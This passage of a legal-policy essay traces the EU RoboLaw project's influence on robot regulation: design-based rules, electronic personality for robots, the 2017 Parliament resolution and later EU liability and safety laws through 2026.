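The researchers knew that design had limits, because some legal rules are too vague to program. The partners noted this when they considered robots that make contracts, such as a care robot that buys medicine. A programmer can specify how the robot signals that it intends to buy, but the law may also expect the parties to act reasonably and fairly. Leenes and colleagues make the same point about data protection, where many rules are deliberately open-ended and some of the main principles may be impossible to encode. Precise rules can also cause problems. For example, a car programmed to drive only on the right could not enter the UK.

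This objection is weaker than it was, because it relied on the premise that programmers would have to write out every rule in advance, and language models can now work with a word like "reasonable" as people use it. It is still hard to ensure beforehand that a machine will apply the word as a court would.

Leenes and colleagues also describe a dilemma between effectiveness and legitimacy. A rule built into a machine can enforce itself, so it may work very well even if nobody had the right to impose it. Their example is DVD region codes, which the entertainment industry used to divide the world market without consulting viewers. Traffic rules built into a driverless car are more legitimate because a legislature made them. Even so, robots are unlikely to come with a full list of what they allow, so users will have to find out by trial and error.

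The legal scholar Roger Brownsword has a deeper objection, which Leenes and colleagues take seriously. He thinks people should do the right thing for the right reasons, and that perfect enforcement takes away the choice. For example, passengers can't choose whether to dodge the fare when a metro turnstile is as tall as a person. People may eventually forget that there was a rule.

The objection applies to some designs much more than others. A care robot that encrypts its recordings mainly removes a chance for someone to misuse them, which is no great moral loss. But if the robot locks the front door or refuses to fetch a second glass of wine, it takes a decision away from the person it is supposed to help. Leenes and colleagues do not reject built-in rules, and think robots in hospitals and on streets need them. They want regulators to study whether these rules can be effective without being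 too rigid, and how much they reduce legitimacy.

### Ethics by design after RoboLaw

In its 2017 resolution, the European Parliament wrote that those who develop and sell AI should build in security and ethics "at the outset". It wanted designs to preserve people's dignity, autonomy and self-determination, especially in care and medicine, and it considered privacy by design essential when robots exchange data with other devices and cloud services. Unlike the RoboLaw researchers, the Parliament started from a list of general principles, the standard four of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice.

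The European Commission followed in November 2021 with guidance on ethics by design for AI, which it used in the ethics review of research projects seeking EU funds. AI4People's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024), a paper from a European forum on AI ethics, defines ethics by design in line with the Commission's guidance. Its definition covers monitoring an AI system in use as well as designing and developing it.

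These similarities are not evidence that the 2016 article influenced either institution. Privacy by design was already an emerging field when RoboLaw reported, and the Commission's guidance grew out of two other EU-funded projects, SHERPA and SIENNA.

It is also uncertain how well general principles apply to particular robots. Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione (2021), in *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design. Learning from Autonomous Cars Ethics*, examined whether a list of ethical requirements for driverless cars would suit other machines. Most of it did, but they had to add the psychological effects of companion robots, including deception. The three then separately ranked how important each requirement was for six types of robot, from medical to military. Their rankings differed with their perspectives and experience, although they had developed the list together.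 This supports RoboLaw's decision to consult widely, but it also suggests that another group could have reached different conclusions about the same robots. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues did not test whether designing robots to meet these requirements leads to better treatment of people.

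## Citations and European law after the article, 2016–2026

Palmerini and Bertolini presented the RoboLaw project to the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee in September 2014, two years before the article came out. Mady Delvaux, a former government minister from Luxembourg who had joined the Parliament that year, became the committee's rapporteur on robotics, responsible for drafting its report.

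Delvaux told Weng (2016), in *A European perspective on robot law*, that she had learned about RoboLaw at a workshop in autumn 2014, probably the same event. She said that the project's outcome "laid the cornerstone of our work" and that it would have been a shame not to react to it. This is good evidence of influence because she was in charge of the report, though politicians can be generous with credit in interviews. Weng had asked her about the Guidelines, so she was crediting them rather than the article.

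The dates also indicate that the article could have affected at most the details of the Parliament's resolution. Delvaux's draft report is from May 2016, while the article received its publisher's identifier in August and appeared in the journal's December volume. Members of the Parliament could have read it before they voted in February 2017, but by July 2016 Delvaux was already describing the robotics agency, the common criteria for testing robots in public and the legal status for robots that ended up in the final text. The resolution does not mention RoboLaw, and its preamble refers instead to an ethics study by the Parliament's own foresight unit.

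### Who cites the article

In July 2026, the University of Bari's record of the article showed 39 citations in Scopus and 25 in Web of Science, the two main academic citation databases. The Scopus figure is a modest four or so a year. Both databases leave out most policy papers, so the counts are weak evidence of who read the article in Brussels.

*Roboethics principles and policies in Europe and North America* (Langman, Capicotto and colleagues, 2021) reviewed how governments had turned ethical principles for robots into policy. It cited the article only for the view that legislators may need both to create new laws and to adapt old ones. It cited the Guidelines for the project's four case studies, and Leenes and colleagues for the speed of technological change. Most of the review team were engineers, the readers Palmerini and colleagues could expect to reach through an engineering journal.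 The review concluded that RoboLaw had created a foundation for European robotics regulation, but did not trace any particular rule to the project.

Specialists in robot law often cite the project's other texts. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021), in *On Healthcare Robots*, argued that healthcare robots need special regulatory attention and a clear classification. They cited the Guidelines and the 2017 article by Leenes and colleagues, but not the 2016 article. Bertolini and Episcopo (2022), in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?*, likewise cited a book chapter on liability that Bertolini and Palmerini had published in 2016. The 2016 article is an eight-page summary, which is enough for mentioning the project but too short for a lawyer arguing about liability. Its citation count is therefore a poor measure of the project's influence.

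### What the Parliament took up in 2017

In its resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a directive on civil law rules for robotics. The Commission can decline such a request if it gives reasons. Several passages are close to what RoboLaw had recommended:

- The Parliament wanted the Commission to consider compulsory insurance for specific categories of robot, with a fund for victims whom no policy covered. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users might have limited liability if they paid into a fund or bought insurance together.
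- It called for minimum professional requirements for surgeons who operate with robots.
- It wanted advanced robots to carry a black box that recorded what they did and the logic behind their decisions. Bertolini had recommended a black box for care robots.
- It proposed a voluntary code of conduct alongside binding law, as Palmerini had.
- It warned that without its own rules Europe might have to live with standards set by other countries, which was Bertolini's argument about international competition.

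So much overlap, together with Delvaux's account, makes RoboLaw's influence on the resolution very likely. But the Parliament had similar advice from its foresight unit, which had also recommended specific changes case by case and a code of conduct, according to *Robotics and AI into healthcare from the perspective of European regulation*. Car insurance is also an obvious model for anyone thinking about accidents with robots.

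The Parliament asked the Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and AI, with regulators and outside experts who would monitor robots across sectors and recommend rules. The agency went further than RoboLaw's liability proposals, which had left technical requirements to Europe's standards organisations. Bertolini welcomed the idea in his April 2017 article for Robohub. He thought standards took too long to write and covered too much at once, and that a European agency could set standards other countries would use. The Commission never created the agency. The AI Office it opened in 2024 deals mainly with general-purpose AI models.

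The resolution departs most clearly from RoboLaw in its reasoning about autonomy. The Parliament argued that the more autonomous robots are, the less they can count as simple tools. It also argued that traditional rules will not suffice when a robot makes its own decisions, because nobody could identify the party who should pay. This argument is too strong, because product liability already identifies the producer. The difficulty is proving a defect, which the Parliament also mentions.

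Another passage would make liability proportional to the instructions a robot had received and to its autonomy, so longer training would mean more responsibility for the trainer. This seems hard to make work, because a hospital that spent six months training a care robot properly could owe more than one that trained it badly for a week. The Parliament also offered a better option, the "risk management approach", which places liability on the person best able to reduce a risk and deal with its effects. Bertolini supported this option because that person can also buy insurance and the victim has only one party to pursue.

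The Parliament also asked for a common definition of "smart robots", based on features such as sensors, the ability to adapt, and "at least a minor physical support". Bertolini had called the search for a definition pointless in 2013, but in 2017 he wrote that legislators needed a broad one, with narrower definitions within it for groups of robots that the same rules could cover. He wanted the broad definition to include software without a physical body, which the Parliament's wording excludes.

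The Parliament also differed from RoboLaw on compensation. It said that, except in cases of property damage, a new law should not restrict the type or amount of damages merely because a non-human agent caused the harm. Under RoboLaw's no-fault scheme for prostheses, users would have given up the chance of a larger award in court.

In *Robots, standards and the law* (2019), Fosch Villaronga and Golia objected that the resolution "lacks technical awareness". Their main example was its most controversial proposal, a legal status for robots.

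### The dispute over electronic personality

The Parliament had asked the Commission to examine, among other options, whether the most sophisticated robots could "in the long run" become electronic persons responsible for the damage they cause. But the same resolution stated that, at least for now, a human must be responsible. Delvaux had told Weng that self-driving cars and drones were more urgent and that electronic personality might come in a second step.

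In April 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics nevertheless signed an open letter to the Commission opposing the proposal. They thought it overestimated what robots could do and owed too much to science fiction. They also argued that no existing model of legal personality would fit robots, because the status of human beings would give them human rights and the status of a company requires people who direct it.

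The first objection is convincing, but it does not apply to Bertolini's position. In his 2017 article, he again defended electronic personality only as a practical tool, this time for registering, insuring and managing some devices. Such a robot would also have people behind it, namely those who supplied its capital.

Bertolini's reading of the resolution was probably too charitable, though. He thought electronic personality would be most useful for AI without a body, but the Parliament's definition of a smart robot does not cover such AI. The Parliament had also suggested that autonomy raised the question of robots' "nature", and it reserved the new status for the most sophisticated machines. RoboLaw had rejected that way of thinking in favour of its functional approach.

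Bertolini and Episcopo later explained that if a robot is a legal person because of what it is, the law may also have to protect the robot's own interests. Granting personality only as a convenient way to set aside money for accidents implies nothing about the robot's rights or moral status. They found no ground for the first kind of personality at present, but thought the second might be desirable for particular applications.

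In October 2020 the Parliament abandoned the idea of legal personality for AI, rejecting it in each of three AI resolutions, on ethics, civil liability and intellectual property. In the liability resolution it wrote that any change to the law should start by clarifying that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". It reasoned that harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. It also proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk systems, with compulsory insurance and a cap on compensation.

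*Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, a response by legal commentators, disputes this reasoning. The commentators argue that companies have no conscience either, so conscience cannot be a condition of legal personality. They also argue that victims would benefit, because they could claim from one identifiable entity instead of searching through contracts between developers and operators in several countries. They concede that businesses might use the new status to escape liability, perhaps with self-driving cars, and that legislators should then rule it out.

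*Robot as Legal Person* (2021) argues against electronic personality because it would put medical robots, military drones and companion robots under one legal model, although they raise different problems. Such personality could also hide the people who are really responsible and move the risk from programmers to those who share a space with the robot. The first objection is very close to RoboLaw's argument for a case-by-case approach. Bertolini and Episcopo accept it, since they want a separate justification for each class of application, and they criticise the Parliament for ruling out electronic personality in every case.

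They are right that the Parliament's refusal was broader than its reasons justified. Still, it is hard to find a case where personality would help much. Suppose a care robot with €50,000 in capital causes an injury with damages of €300,000. The victim loses €250,000 unless the law also requires insurance. But if insurance covers the whole amount, the insurer of the robot's owner or manufacturer could pay the victim just as easily. The victim needs one clear defendant, and legislators can provide one by making a single human or company liable, as Bertolini himself proposed in 2017.

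Bertolini continued to defend the wider method in a 2020 study for the European Parliament, calling it a "class-of-applications-by-class-of-applications" approach. The study assesses existing law separately for different technologies and includes drones, which RoboLaw had left out.

### Liability law in December 2026

The Commission revised product liability for all products instead of proposing the directive on robots that the Parliament had requested. The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so a robot sold earlier stays under the 1985 rules. The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts must take account of a product's ability to learn after its sale, and a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply one needed for safety.

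The directive deals with one of Bertolini's main complaints, the difficulty of proving a defect in a complicated machine. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that a defect is likely. A patient could use these rules to obtain a surgical robot's log, though RoboLaw proposed that patients have it on request, without going to court.

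The EU did the reverse of what Bertolini had recommended on the chilling effect of liability. Under the new directive, member states may not limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to the victim, which rules out the exemption he proposed for certified prostheses and cars. The 1985 directive let governments cap a producer's total liability for injuries from identical items with the same defect, but the new one removes that option. Governments may set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for victims who go uncompensated because nobody is held liable or the liable party is insolvent. RoboLaw's proposed fund for prostheses would have replaced lawsuits and might have used public money.

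The directive contradicts the case-by-case approach by putting a robotic hand, a driverless car and a vacuum cleaner under the same liability rules. This is defensible, since RoboLaw had given legislators little evidence for treating them differently. A single set of rules also saves courts from having to decide which class a new machine belongs to. But prostheses remain difficult to insure.

In September 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for cases that depend on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

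The proposal mostly contradicted RoboLaw's method because it would have applied to AI as a technology, although it had some special rules for high-risk systems. Its withdrawal did not bring the EU closer to that method, because no rules for particular robots replaced it. Negligence claims against a surgeon or the user of a care robot still depend on national law, and the differences between countries that Palmerini and her colleagues wanted Europe to reduce remain.

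### Safety law in December 2026

RoboLaw's approach fits European safety law much better. The AI Act of 2024 follows it in part, since most of the Act's duties depend on what a system is for. The strictest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk systems, which either have a listed sensitive use, such as recruitment or policing, or are part of products that already need an independent safety assessment. But the Act covers AI in general and defines it by technical features, including some degree of autonomy, which is the kind of starting point the project had avoided.

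Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch criticised the Commission's 2021 draft because its list of sensitive uses left out healthcare, and concluded that medical AI would escape the strict requirements. They overlooked that these requirements also apply, through product law, to AI in many medical devices. Their worry is more justified for a companion robot that is sold to lonely people and has no medical purpose. Such a robot may fall outside both the list and the product-law route, even though it raises many of the concerns about dignity and dependence that RoboLaw discussed.

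The Act's technology-based approach also has a drawback. A surgical robot that only follows the surgeon's hands may contain no AI, in which case the Act does not apply. Where it does apply, the Act requires hospitals to have trained people oversee high-risk systems, but it does not create the European certificate for surgeons that the project proposed. It does require high-risk systems to keep logs, which is similar to the black box.

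In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems until, at the latest, December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules. The delay gives manufacturers and standards bodies more time, but more robots will reach the market before the rules apply.

Cars are the clearest example of the case-by-case approach. The AI Act leaves most requirements for AI in vehicles to vehicle legislation, and since 2022 the EU has had separate technical rules for approving automated driving systems. Insurance and compensation for road accidents still differ between countries, so it is still up to national governments whether to adopt the Swedish-style system that RoboLaw suggested.

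The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027, combines general and specific rules. Its basic safety requirements cover machines as different as excavators and domestic robots, while additional requirements address particular risks, such as those of mobile machines that work without a driver. An independent body must assess any machine that relies on self-learning software for a safety function. Manufacturers who follow the official European standards are presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover, much as Bertolini wanted.

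The regulation also requires certain software-based safety systems to record data about their decisions and keep it for a year. This resembles his black box, but is meant to let authorities check compliance. An injured user would have to ask a court for the data under the new liability rules.

None of this shows that RoboLaw shaped safety law. The EU had separate rules for vehicles, machinery and medical devices long before 2014, and later legislators mostly built on them. The project contributed the argument that robots should stay under these separate rules, with better standards, and the EU has broadly kept them there.

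RoboLaw underestimated the cost of complying with several laws at once. A rehabilitation robot with AI and an internet connection has to meet medical device rules, the AI Act and cybersecurity requirements. *Rehabilitation robotics and allied digital technologies*, a 2025 position paper from a medical robotics initiative, accepts that these rules exist to protect patients, but warns that they raise the cost of design and development and so affect whether hospitals adopt the robots. For a small company making such a robot, this predictable expense may now be a greater deterrent than the lawsuits that worried Bertolini.
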